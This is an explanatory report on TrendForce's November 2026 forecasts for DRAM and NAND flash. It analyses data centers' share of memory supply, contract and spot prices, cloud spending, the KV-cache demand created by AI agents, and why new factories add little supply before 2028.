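# TrendForce's November 2026 forecasts for memory chips: data centers' share of supply and the expected end of price rises

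## The memory market and what TrendForce forecast in November 2026

TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, tracks and forecasts memory chip prices. In November 2026, it forecast that data centers would take around half of the world's memory in 2027. It expected the price of DRAM, the working memory of computers, to stop rising in the second half of 2027 and to fall in 2028. It also lowered its 2027 revenue forecasts because some Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders.

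The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip makers, put memory at 50–55% of all chip sales in July 2026, up from 20–30% in the past. 정 (2026) reports these figures in *AI 붐에 메모리 '질주'⋯반도체 매출 절반 넘었다*, an article in the South Korean outlet iNews24, along with a forecast by the investment firm Susquehanna that total chip sales would reach $1.5 trillion in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure.

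### What each kind of memory does in a data center

Nearly every computer, phone and server contains two kinds of memory chip, DRAM and NAND flash. DRAM holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second unless the chip refreshes it, so it loses its contents when the power goes off. NAND flash traps its charge behind an insulating layer and keeps it for years without power, but takes far longer to read and write than DRAM.

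NAND flash is also much cheaper. On November 27, 2026, a 16-gigabit (two-gigabyte) DRAM chip of the current DDR5 generation cost $60.33 on the open market, or $3.77 per gigabit. Four days earlier, a 512-gigabit NAND chip, still on its wafer, cost $13.79, or less than 3 cents per gigabit. Both prices are from 권 (2026), *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, also from iNews24. Because DRAM costs about 140 times as much per gigabit, data centers use it only for what a processor needs at once and leave the rest on flash.

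The most specialized DRAM is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Makers stack several DRAM chips and place the stack beside an AI processor. A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in HBM while the model runs, and the processor reads them again for each new piece of text. The speed of this reading often limits how fast the model answers. HBM needs more silicon wafer per bit than other DRAM, so a factory that switches wafers to HBM produces fewer bits overall.

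All other DRAM is called conventional DRAM (some sources write "general-purpose"). Phones, PCs and servers use it. In servers, it comes as modules that plug in near the central processor and hold the data and programs of ordinary computing. This server DRAM matters more to AI than it did two years ago because an AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps, repeatedly uses ordinary software on central processors to search, run code and query databases. Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, credits agents with "unprecedented demand for conventional DRAM", as TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reported on November 11. According to Counterpoint, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because conventional DRAM revenue grew faster.

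Data centers use NAND flash mostly in enterprise SSDs, solid-state drives built for continuous use in servers. These drives store training data, saved copies of models and documents that models retrieve. When an operator starts a model, its parameters move from the drives through server DRAM into HBM. In DRAMeXchange's *AI Architecture Evolution Set to Drive Memory Market Revenue* (2026), a January release, TrendForce tied demand for DRAM to model size, long inputs and many tasks running at once.

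Samsung and SK hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's DRAM. Samsung led in the third quarter of 2026 with 38% of revenue, according to Counterpoint. The main Chinese maker is CXMT, and TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) projected that CXMT's output and revenue would grow much faster than the industry average.

More companies compete in NAND, where the same three firms face Kioxia of Japan, Sandisk of the United States and the Chinese maker YMTC. Counterpoint put Samsung's share of bits shipped in the second quarter of 2026 at 25%, SK hynix's (including its subsidiary Solidigm) at 22%, and third-placed YMTC's at 14%. TrendForce ranked Micron third by revenue, but counted only publicly listed brands, as its *Press Center* shows for August. Chinese output is growing, and in July TrendForce (2026) expected new equipment to lift Chinese suppliers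 to nearly 19% of the world's NAND bits.

### Counting in bits, and the prices buyers pay

Chips differ in how much they hold, so the industry measures memory by capacity, counting one 16-gigabit chip as much as two 8-gigabit chips. "Bit supply" is the capacity that makers produce in a period, and "bit demand" is the capacity that customers want. The average selling price is revenue divided by bits sold. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어*, Samsung had 28% of the industry's NAND revenue in the second quarter and 25% of the bits, so it earned roughly 12% more per bit than the industry average.

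Large buyers such as cloud providers, server makers and phone brands negotiate a contract price with memory makers, usually for a quarter. In September 2026 the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $48. Talks often continue after the quarter begins. On October 29, 2025, four weeks into the fourth quarter, buyers and makers had still not agreed on final prices for server DRAM. That day, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the forecast increase in conventional DRAM prices for the quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. These percentages are changes from the previous quarter, so a forecast of "10–15%" followed by "5–10%" means prices keep rising, but more slowly.

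The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate purchase on the open market. On November 27 it was $60.33 for the same kind of chip that large buyers got for $48 two months earlier. Spot buyers tend to be smaller firms or firms in a hurry. Electronics Media's *Memory Spot Price Update*, which reprints a TrendForce commentary from 2026, describes buyers who were willing to pay more because they needed stock for urgent orders, while sellers kept raising their quotes. Spot prices change daily, and traders often read them as an early sign of where contract prices are going. Contract prices also influence spot prices. The same commentary reports that higher-than-expected contract settlements for NAND flash supported spot quotes.

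The gap between the two prices was wider for older DDR4 memory. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs had a contract price of $27.50 in October, a record, and a spot price of $42.71 on November 27, about 55% more. A gap like that normally means contract prices have room to rise. Spot prices had fallen from the previous trading day, by 0.95% for the DDR4 chip and 0.71% for DDR5, but a one-day fall is weak evidence of a turn.

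A long-term agreement is a supply contract that lasts several years and may fix volumes, prices or both. SK hynix said in October that such agreements already covered more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) found these contracts spreading among large buyers, who then depend less on the spot market, and suggested that they might dampen the swings DRAM is known for. As they spread, they also make prices harder for outsiders to track, because spot quotes cover a smaller part of the trade and a quarterly contract price may no longer be what the largest customers pay.

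### How far prices had moved by the autumn of 2026

Counterpoint put worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at just under $200 billion, which is 369% more than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as much. Almost all of the growth came from higher prices, since shipments, counted in bits, rose only about 4%. The average price per bit was therefore about 4.5 times as high as in the third quarter of 2025 (4.69 / 1.04).

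The 4% rise in shipments may be quarterly rather than yearly. TechRadar reports it alongside yearly revenue growth but describes it as a rise "in the quarter". If Counterpoint meant growth since the second quarter, shipments could have risen by more over the full year, which would make the price multiple smaller. If bits had grown by 20%, for example, the multiple would be about 3.9. Either way, prices would have risen several times over.

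Counterpoint's average across all DRAM was $1.90 per gigabit. At that price, $200 billion buys about 105 billion gigabits, or 13 billion gigabytes, in one quarter. Dividing the price by the 4.5-fold increase gives an average of about 42 cents a year earlier. MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, said in October that DRAM had once cost 20 to 30 cents per gigabit and now cost about $2. In the previous boom, server module prices peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018, though that figure is not quite comparable with an average across all DRAM.

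Contract prices for individual chips rose faster than the average. The price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold in eleven months, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. That is $3.00 per gigabit, far above Counterpoint's $1.90. Counterpoint's figure is an average over every type of DRAM and every kind of deal, including older contracts, so it can easily be that far below the current price of one product.

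The buyers behind this were mainly cloud providers, the companies that run large data centers and rent out computing. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), from August, forecast that major providers' capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. Makers of consumer devices had to compete with them for the same chips. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. Samsung, which sells memory chips and also makes phones, earned a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (roughly $80 billion) in the third quarter, while its mobile and network division made a loss.

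Price rises were already slowing by then. Counterpoint saw smaller increases after the first half of the year, and the benchmark price of a 128-gigabit NAND chip stayed at $30.61 in October after 21 months of rises. TrendForce forecast that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

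### TrendForce and its price service

DRAMeXchange, the source of several of the prices above, belongs to TrendForce. It publishes average spot and contract prices for standard products such as the 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, and news agencies, brokers and the memory trade quote them as benchmarks. Despite its name, it is not like a stock exchange, where every trade leaves a public record. Buyers and sellers negotiate contract prices privately, so anyone compiling them has to ask the people involved.

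TrendForce's press releases give price ranges and reasons, but typically not who supplied the information or how many companies the staff spoke to. Their content gives some idea of the method. The spot commentaries describe inquiries, sellers' quotes and buyers' target prices, and the October 2025 release describes how willing suppliers were to raise their quotes in ongoing talks. Such knowledge comes from regular contact with sales and purchasing staff. It is probably good evidence of how negotiations are going in a given week, but poorer evidence of what customers will want in eighteen months, which the customers themselves may not know.

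TrendForce sells its detailed data through memberships and single reports, including a monthly report on DRAM contract prices, monthly data sheets for DRAM and NAND flash, and a quarterly price forecast. The five-page *AI Reshapes Memory* costs $2,000 with a corporate license. Memory makers and their customers are the obvious clients, since both want to know what everyone else is paying before they negotiate. A TrendForce forecast may therefore have some effect on the negotiations it describes.

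People who don't pay for TrendForce's research mostly see the main conclusions of its forecasts and a few of the inputs, but seldom the full model. Its press center has more than 1,300 free releases on semiconductors, with quarterly price ranges, revenue rankings and the main reasons for each forecast. The free January 2026 release on AI and memory revenue covers much of the same material as the $2,000 report. The paid price forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 is dated September 24, and the trade press had published its headline ranges by October 2.

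### The statements of November 2026

TrendForce released its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 piece by piece, and they reached most readers through the Asian business press.

- November 18: At an event in Seoul, TrendForce forecast that the average selling price of general-purpose DRAM would rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, then by 5–10%, 3–8%, 0–5% and 0–5% in the four quarters of 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) adds a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM.
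- November 25: TrendForce lowered its forecasts of 2027 revenue to $1,153 billion for DRAM and $419.3 billion for NAND flash, after some cloud providers had reduced their orders. Those sums are still 69% and 29% above 2026, as IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reported the same day.
- November 27: TrendForce set out two scenarios for DRAM contract prices, a base case and a pessimistic or bear case. In the base case the increases shrink through 2027, prices may go flat in the second half and they fall in 2028, according to 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026).
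- Also in November: TrendForce estimated that data centers will take nearly 44% of the world's DRAM and over half of its NAND flash in 2027, which is a share of the memory supply and not of anyone's budget.

TrendForce's price forecasts weakened over the month. TechRadar reports that on November 6 the firm still expected DRAM price increases to gain momentum in the first quarter of 2027. On November 18 in Seoul, it forecast a rise of 5–10% for that quarter, below the 10–15% it gave for the quarter before. Either the firm changed its mind or the earlier remark was about particular products; TechRadar gives no number for it. Flat prices in late 2027 were the low end of the forecast range on November 18. By November 27 they were part of TrendForce's main scenario, and the firm also gave a worse one.

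News reports left out some of this detail. On November 28, the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 ran a brief, *机构：预估2027年存储器产值增速放缓* (2026), that repeated the revenue forecasts from TrendForce's official account and rounded the DRAM figure to $1.15 trillion, as most reports do. The same day, Morales (2026), writing in English in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, put the price forecast into a headline, saying that prices would stabilize in 2027 and drop in 2028 but not that this was the base case.

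## What data centers' share of memory measures

TrendForce estimates that data centers will take nearly 44% of the world's DRAM and over half of its NAND flash in 2027. Reports of the estimate omit the unit of measurement, the shares for earlier years and the definition of "data center", which could mean every server or only the servers that run AI. On its own, the estimate can't show whether data centers' share is rising or falling. IT之家 and 권 both covered the revenue forecasts that TrendForce cut on November 25, but neither mentions the estimate.

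The missing unit matters because the same deliveries could make up 44%, 51% or 53% of the world's DRAM, depending on the unit.

### Bits, wafers and revenue

An analyst can measure the share in three ways:

- The bit share is the storage capacity that data centers buy, divided by the capacity that all customers buy. It is the best guide to how much memory remains for phones and PCs.
- The wafer share is the silicon area that makers use for data center memory, divided by the area they use for all memory. It shows how much of the factories' work goes to data centers.
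- The revenue share is what data centers pay, divided by what all customers pay. It changes when prices change, even if every customer gets the same chips as before.

For DRAM, the three measures differ because HBM needs more wafer area per bit and some products cost more per bit than others. In the example below, every number except the 44 is invented. Makers sell 100 bits of DRAM, and data centers buy 44 of them, including 10 bits of HBM. Each HBM bit needs three times the wafer area of any other bit. Data centers pay 1.3 times as much per bit as everyone else.

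| | Bits | Wafer area | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 44 | 64 | 57.2 |
| Everyone else | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 113.2 |
| Data centers' share | 44% | 53% | 51% |

The wafer figure of 64 is 34 for the ordinary bits plus 30 for the HBM. If TrendForce's 44% were a share of wafers, data centers with the same mix of products would take about 35% of the bits. If it were a share of revenue, they would take about 38%.

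The 30% price premium is the least certain number here, because HBM has not always cost more than other DRAM. Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), which covers an August TrendForce release, reports that contract prices of server DDR5 were on course to rise by about 270% in 2026, while the price of HBM4 stayed flat from the second quarter on. TrendForce expected HBM prices to rise by 70–140% in 2027. EconoTimes reported a 2027 price of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4. Together, these figures imply a 2026 price of very roughly $1.80 to $2.30, well below the $3.00 that large buyers paid for ordinary DDR5 in September. This fits Counterpoint's observation that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell while HBM sales nearly doubled.

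In 2027 HBM should again cost more per bit than DDR5, but perhaps not by much. If HBM4 sells for $4.25, the middle of TrendForce's range, and all other DRAM sells for $3.50, data centers in the example pay only 5% more per bit than other customers. Their revenue share is then 45%, close to their bit share. Revenue shares also go out of date quickly. In May, TrendForce put 2026 NAND revenue at $270.6 billion, but its November figures imply about $325 billion, about 20% more.

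### TrendForce's higher figure for 2026

In August, TrendForce published a share measured in bits, estimating that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, would together make up 51% of DRAM supply in 2026. It also expected the combined bit supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by 27% in 2027, as makers moved to newer processes and opened new factories.

The 44% share is hard to reconcile with these figures. If makers produce 100 bits in 2026 and 51 go into servers, the server part grows to about 65 bits in 2027. For 65 bits to be 44% of the total, DRAM output would have to grow by 47% in one year, to 147 bits. The supply for phones, PCs and everything else would then grow by 68%, from 49 bits to 82, but the companies that buy from this supply expect it to shrink.

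TrendForce's own revenue and price forecasts imply much slower growth in output. Chaining its quarterly price changes for server DDR5 in 2026 with its November forecasts for general-purpose DRAM in 2027, using the middle of each range, gives an average price in 2027 about 40% above the 2026 average. TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow by 69%, so the number of bits would grow by about 20% (1.69 / 1.40), or less if HBM's larger price increase raises the average price. With 20% more bits, the server share in 2027 would be 54%, ten percentage points above the November estimate.

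A difference in units is unlikely to explain the gap. Counting wafers would raise the share, since all the HBM goes to data centers. Counting revenue could lower it from 54% to 44%, but only if data centers paid about a third less per bit than everyone else. Some of them have contracts with price ceilings, but a discount that large would be surprising in a year when HBM prices are rising steeply. Reduced orders from Chinese cloud providers don't explain the gap either, because TrendForce expects other cloud providers to buy the DRAM they gave up.

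The remaining possibility is that TrendForce defined "data center" more narrowly in November. Companies also put RDIMMs into servers in offices, factories and telephone exchanges. TrendForce may have left these out, or counted only large cloud providers. About a fifth of all server memory would have to go to such places to bring 54% down to 44%, which is possible. If "data center" meant only AI servers, the figure would exclude the ordinary servers that cloud providers also buy in large numbers.

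The August figure of 51% for 2026 leaves out LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM that phones use, although TrendForce's price table lists it among the main products that cloud providers buy. Including the LPDDR5X in servers would raise that figure and widen its gap with the 44% for 2027. Whatever explains the gap, the two figures aren't comparable, and they are no evidence that data centers' share is about to fall.

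Other published shares are less precise. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that Gerry Chen, chief executive of the Taiwanese memory-module maker Team Group, said in November that AI servers and enterprise applications were taking most DRAM output. That is consistent with TrendForce's 51%, and Chen's category is about as broad as TrendForce's because it includes business uses other than AI. Chen did not specify the unit in which the share was measured.

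TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) describes AI components, chiefly HBM and high-capacity enterprise SSDs, as low in unit volume but responsible for most memory revenue. It counts DRAM and NAND flash together, in a market it then expected to reach $706 billion in 2026. AI could therefore account for well over half of memory revenue in TechInsights' figures while data centers as a whole take 44% of DRAM bits in TrendForce's, and both firms could be right.

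### The NAND flash estimate

The "over half" figure for NAND flash has the same gaps as the DRAM figure, and it is easy to confuse with another figure. On December 2, TrendForce reported that most NAND suppliers had already allocated half of their 2027 production capacity under long-term agreements (박, 2026, *D램 이어 낸드도 AI 특수…내년 생산량 절반 선점*). That figure measures capacity under contract to any customer, so it can include phone makers' agreements and leave out memory that data center operators buy quarter by quarter. The two halves probably overlap a good deal, but neither can be used to confirm the other.

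Data centers' share of NAND flash is smaller when measured in wafers than in bits, the opposite of DRAM. NAND has no equivalent of HBM in this calculation, and data centers buy many drives with QLC flash, which stores four bits in each memory cell. The more common TLC flash stores three, so QLC needs about a quarter less silicon for the same capacity. If data centers take 52 of every 100 NAND bits, half of them QLC, and everyone else buys TLC, data centers use 49% of the wafer area. A claim that they take "over half" of NAND could therefore be true of bits but not of wafer area.

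The evidence is better for the direction of change in data centers' share. In the third quarter of 2026, the five largest NAND makers had combined revenue of $86.25 billion, 25% more than in the second. TrendForce attributed the increase to sales of enterprise SSDs for AI servers, which made up for weaker sales to phone and PC makers. Micron's revenue from data center SSDs was more than ten times as high as a year earlier.

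Some Chinese cloud providers have cut their orders for enterprise SSDs by more than North American providers have added, according to 권. TrendForce reported the cut and data centers' share in the same month, but it is unclear whether the share already accounts for the lost orders. If it doesn't, the actual share could be below the "over half" that TrendForce gave.

### Memory's share of cloud providers' spending

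In August TrendForce forecast that DRAM and NAND flash together would account for 47% of major cloud providers' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026). Capital expenditure is what a company spends on things it will use for years, which for a cloud provider include land, buildings, power equipment, networks and processors as well as memory. The 68% is therefore memory's share of cloud providers' investment, and it can rise while data centers' share of the world's DRAM, the 44%, falls, or the reverse.

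Memory is hard to count in a cloud provider's budget because much of it comes inside other products. Nvidia buys HBM from memory makers and sells it as part of an AI processor, and server makers install modules and drives before delivery. TrendForce presumably counts HBM, since it includes HBM prices among the causes of the increase. Evertiq doesn't explain whether TrendForce values HBM at the memory maker's price or includes Nvidia's markup, which would give a higher share.

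Most of the rise comes from prices. Server DRAM contract prices rose by 64% in the second half of 2025, and another 270% rise in 2026 would bring them to about six times their mid-2025 level. Enterprise SSD prices would reach about 4.5 times their mid-2025 level, after increases of 35% and 235% over the same periods. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體吃掉AI資本支出！2027年占比達68%* that TrendForce attributes part of the growth in capital expenditure to memory contract prices, so some of the 98% increase in spending in 2026 buys no additional equipment.

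Expensive memory may also change what cloud providers order. TrendForce suggested in August that they might have to spend more to get the AI processors they had planned, or design systems with less memory. It also noted on DRAMeXchange that some cloud providers had reported negative free cash flow in 2026, meaning they spent more than their business brought in. It called their response to high memory prices a key variable.

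Gavin Baker, who runs the hedge fund Atreides Management, gives a much lower estimate for 2027. He expects the largest cloud companies to put 30–40% of their capital expenditure into DRAM, according to TechNews' *SpaceX 投資明星：DRAM 將狂吸資料中心 3-4 成支出* (2026). His estimate leaves out NAND flash. In TrendForce's November forecasts, DRAM brings in 73% of memory revenue in 2027. If cloud providers split their purchases the same way, DRAM alone would be about 50% of their spending, which explains about 18 points of the difference between Baker's range and 68%. The remaining 10 to 20 points are either a real disagreement or the result of a different list of companies.

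### Whether the two shares fit together

TrendForce's dollar totals allow a rough test. Its November revenue forecasts for DRAM and NAND flash add up to $1,572 billion in 2027, and its growth rates imply about $1,007 billion for 2026. If data centers pay average prices, their shares of revenue equal their shares of supply, 44% for DRAM and 50% for NAND. If all of these data centers also belong to the major cloud providers, those providers would spend $717 billion on memory in 2027. The other figures follow from TrendForce's August percentages.

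| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All DRAM and NAND revenue | $1,007 billion | $1,572 billion |
| Cloud providers' memory purchases | $330 billion | $717 billion |
| Their share of all memory revenue | 33% | 46% |
| Their capital expenditure | $703 billion | $1,054 billion |
| Capital expenditure other than memory | $373 billion | $337 billion |

For 2027 alone, the shares are compatible if major cloud providers invest a little over $1 trillion. Each additional $100 billion would add $68 billion to their memory purchases and about four percentage points to their share of memory revenue, which would reach 56% if they invested $1.3 trillion.

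The change from 2026 to 2027 is harder to believe. TrendForce forecasts that capital expenditure will grow by 50%, but memory's share rises so much that spending on everything else falls by 9%. The 9% figure depends only on the August percentages. Cloud providers would be buying much more HBM, which is useless without an AI processor, while spending less on processors, buildings and power combined.

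The August figures also require very large price increases. Cloud providers' spending on memory would grow by 117%. If the amount they buy grows by 27%, in line with TrendForce's forecast for server DRAM and HBM, the average price they pay must rise by 71%. The November forecasts imply a price increase of roughly 40% for conventional DRAM and almost no change in the yearly average price of NAND flash, since NAND revenue grows by 29% and output by 25–30%. Only HBM, at 70–140%, is clearly in the right range, and it is a minority of what cloud providers buy.

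If prices rise by an average of 45% and TrendForce's August forecast for capital expenditure is unchanged, memory's share in 2027 would be roughly 58%. The 68% figure predates the November cuts and is probably too high, judging by TrendForce's later forecasts. The same correction would lower cloud providers' share of memory revenue for any given level of investment.

### Who gets the rest

If data centers take 44% of DRAM and a little over half of NAND flash, the rest goes to makers of phones, PCs, cars and other devices, and perhaps to companies that run their own servers. Some of it passes through module makers, which buy chips and assemble them into memory modules and drives. Independent module makers had DRAM revenue of $21.2 billion in 2025, up 59%, according to the German magazine speicherguide.de in *Trendforce* (2026). Kingston accounted for 62% of that revenue. The module makers'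 total for the year was about half of DRAM makers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

Module makers report the largest reductions:

- In July the chief executive of Apacer said that DRAM supply to module makers could fall by more than 70% in 2027, according to Uko (2026), in *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*.
- In September, while memory makers were signing more long-term agreements, Chen of Team Group described notices that module makers had just received and expected the shortage to get worse in 2027, as reported by Han (2026), in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*.
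- In October industry sources expected supply from the leading DRAM makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, according to Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*.

The October range probably describes deliveries to customers without priority. It can hardly describe total output, since TrendForce expects output to grow. Even with contracts, these customers may not get enough memory. Chen said that Team Group received too little under its contracts and had to buy the rest on the spot market for 30–50% more.

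These companies have a financial interest in the market they describe. Apacer had stockpiled $383 million of memory by July and raised another $124 million to secure supply. A stockpile gains value when customers expect scarcity. Team Group's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods, rose from 42.8% to 49.3% between the second and third quarters. The companies' accounts of their own deliveries are probably reliable, but their forecasts for 2027 deserve more caution.

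A 70% fall in module makers' supply also doesn't mean that everyone outside the data center gets less. In the August figures, servers take 51 in 2026 and about 65 in 2027, on a scale where total DRAM output in 2026 is 100. The amount left for other buyers shrinks only if total output grows by less than 14%. If it grows by 20%, they get 13% more in total than in 2026. Module makers could still lose most of their supply, because memory makers can serve large phone and PC brands first. Business customers have also become more important to module makers. They provided 64.6% of Team Group's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 24.6% a year earlier, a rise Chen attributed to market demand.

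Phone makers have more bargaining power, but they are selling fewer phones. The market research firm IDC expects worldwide shipments to fall by 16.7% in 2026. In November 2025 it had expected a fall of 0.9%, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Demand destruction is now measurable*, a report written by the AI model Claude. The same report gives IDC's counts for the third quarter of 2026, which show falls of 22% for phones and 20.1% for PCs. It also gives a forecast that phone shipments will fall another 2.9% in 2027. Apple raised the price of its iPhone 18 Pro phones by $100 and has since reportedly ordered fewer parts for them, according to Herbst.

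TrendForce also expects PC and phone makers to put less NAND in each device so that they don't have to raise prices as much. If phone shipments fall by 2.9% and the average phone has 10% less storage (an invented figure), phones would need about 13% fewer NAND bits. Data centers' share would then go up even if they bought no more than before.

Carmakers also compete with AI companies for the same kinds of chips. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, links demand for HBM to shortages across industries. Neither a car nor a phone can ship without its memory, so even a small shortfall can hold up a product worth much more than the missing chips. The share of bits a buyer gets is therefore a poor measure of the harm from a shortage.

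## Why TrendForce expects DRAM to stay scarce through 2027

TrendForce expects buyers to order more DRAM in 2027 than makers can deliver. It kept that view when it cut its revenue forecasts on November 25. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects supply to stay tight all year and prices to rise by less each quarter. Some cloud providers had reduced their orders, but IT之家 reported that TrendForce still expected demand for DRAM, measured in bits, to grow markedly over the year.

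### What counts as a shortage

DRAM is in shortage when buyers order more than makers can supply at the current contract price. TrendForce measures the shortage with a "sufficiency ratio", which is presumably supply divided by demand, minus one. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (July 30, 2026) puts the ratio at about -1% to -2% for 2026 and forecasts a wider gap in 2027. At the 2026 ratio, buyers get 98 or 99 of every 100 gigabytes they want.

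That is a small gap for a year in which prices rose several-fold, probably because orders depend on price. A phone maker that drops a model because DRAM costs too much no longer orders memory for it, so the ratio excludes that lost demand. The remaining buyers can hardly do without DRAM and pay a great deal to have their orders filled.

Price increases can get smaller while the shortage continues. In an invented example, makers supply 100 units a quarter, buyers at first order 106, and every 1% increase in price reduces orders by 0.3%. Price increases of 8%, 5% and 3% in three successive quarters would bring orders down to about 101, still more than makers supply.

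Contracts can also keep a price flat during a shortage. Makers negotiate HBM prices once a year, so HBM contracts missed most of the 2026 price rise, as TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) explains. Some long-term agreements signed since the second quarter of 2026 have price ceilings, according to TrendForce. When a contract keeps the price from rising, makers have to choose which customers to supply, and the price is a poor guide to scarcity. On August 4, the Taiwanese trade daily DIGITIMES cited industry sources saying that the three largest makers had already sold all their DRAM and HBM capacity for 2027.

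### Agents and the KV cache

The first reason TrendForce gives for rising demand is AI agents. A chatbot answers a question with one call to a language model, while an agent calls the model again after every search, file or test result, and each call includes the history of the task so far. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand*, released in May 2026, describes a change from single queries to continuous cycles and states that heavy users of agents consume up to four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as before.

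The history takes up memory because of the way models read. To produce the next token, a model relates it to all earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, in every layer of the network. Computing them again for each new token would waste most of the processor's time, so the server stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

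where the 2 stands for the key and the value, and the heads are parallel units within a layer. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, which is typical of large open models from 2024. Each token takes 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte.

| Length of the text | KV cache |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens (a short chat) | 0.33 GB |
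| 100,000 tokens (a long agent task) | 33 GB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 328 GB |

The model's parameters take another 140 GB at 2 bytes each. An AI processor with 288 GB of HBM therefore has room for the model and the caches of four agents with 100,000 tokens each. A thousand of these agents would need 33 TB of cache, more than the total HBM in a rack of 72 processors.

Agents also spend much of their time waiting for other software. While they wait, the operator can leave the cache in HBM, move it to server DRAM or an SSD, or delete it and recompute it later. TrendForce writes that the cost of recomputing grows exponentially. That is an overstatement for standard models, where doubling the length of the text at most quadruples the work, but even this growth makes recomputing long texts expensive. Moving idle caches to server DRAM is often the cheapest choice, so agents increase demand for conventional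 DRAM as well as HBM. In April, TechInsights (2026) similarly called server memory a primary design constraint, now that models handle inputs of up to millions of tokens and thousands of sessions at once.

However, the cache per token is shrinking. Storing each number in one byte instead of two halves it, and many newer models compress the keys and values much further. Agents that work from the same documents can share part of a cache. Demand for memory grows only if the amount of text in use grows faster than these savings, and the May release has no figures for either.

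### More processors and more servers

The ordinary software that agents use runs on central processors (CPUs), which need DRAM of their own. According to TrendForce, AI servers traditionally had one CPU for every eight AI processors (GPUs). Newer designs have one for every four, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two. For 72 GPUs, going from the traditional ratio to the NVL72's raises the number of CPUs from 9 to 36, which quadruples the DRAM attached to them if each CPU keeps the same amount.

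Part of this increase is already in the 2026 figures, because the earlier Blackwell version of Nvidia's NVL72 rack had the same ratio. Further growth in 2027 would have to come from other designs, more racks or separate CPU servers. Cloud providers were already buying more separate CPU servers in late 2025. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributes the fourth quarter's price increases to additional RDIMM orders as providers expanded their general-purpose servers along with their AI servers.

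The July 30 outlook also forecasts that server shipments will grow faster in 2027 than the 17% of 2026. TrendForce bases this on investment by North American cloud providers, new server CPUs from Intel and AMD, and commercial use of AI agents. It expects each server to hold more memory, too. In June it had reported that custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, were moving from 96 or 192 GB of HBM to 216 or 288 GB in 2026. TrendForce expects phone and laptop shipments to fall again in 2027, reducing demand for memory in those devices.

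### Why new factories help little before 2028

High prices would normally lead makers to produce more, and they have the money to do so. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*, published on November 13, 2025, put the industry's capital spending on DRAM at $53.7 billion in 2025 and $61.3 billion in 2026, a 14% increase.

| | 2026 spending on DRAM | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
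| SK hynix | $20.5 billion | +17% |
| Samsung | $20.0 billion | +11% |
| Micron | $13.5 billion | +23% |

TrendForce's later revenue figures imply that DRAM sales were about $153 billion in 2025 and will be about $682 billion in 2026, so capital spending would fall from 35% of revenue in 2025 to 9% in 2026. The 2026 spending estimate is old and probably too low. TrendForce's *DRAM/NAND Flash 2026 Capex* (2025) mentioned possible upward revisions, and by July 2026 the firm was describing makers as increasing their spending. It sells newer figures, including some for 2027, in a report dated October 1, 2026. But even twice the original estimate would be less than a fifth of 2026 revenue.

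In late 2025, DRAM makers had little room for more machines because their cleanrooms, halls with filtered air and very little vibration, were nearly full. According to TrendForce, only Samsung and SK hynix could add a little capacity, while Micron had to wait for its ID1 plant in the United States, which it could not open before 2027. Makers therefore spent much of their 2026 budgets on newer production processes, which fit more bits on a wafer, and on equipment for HBM.

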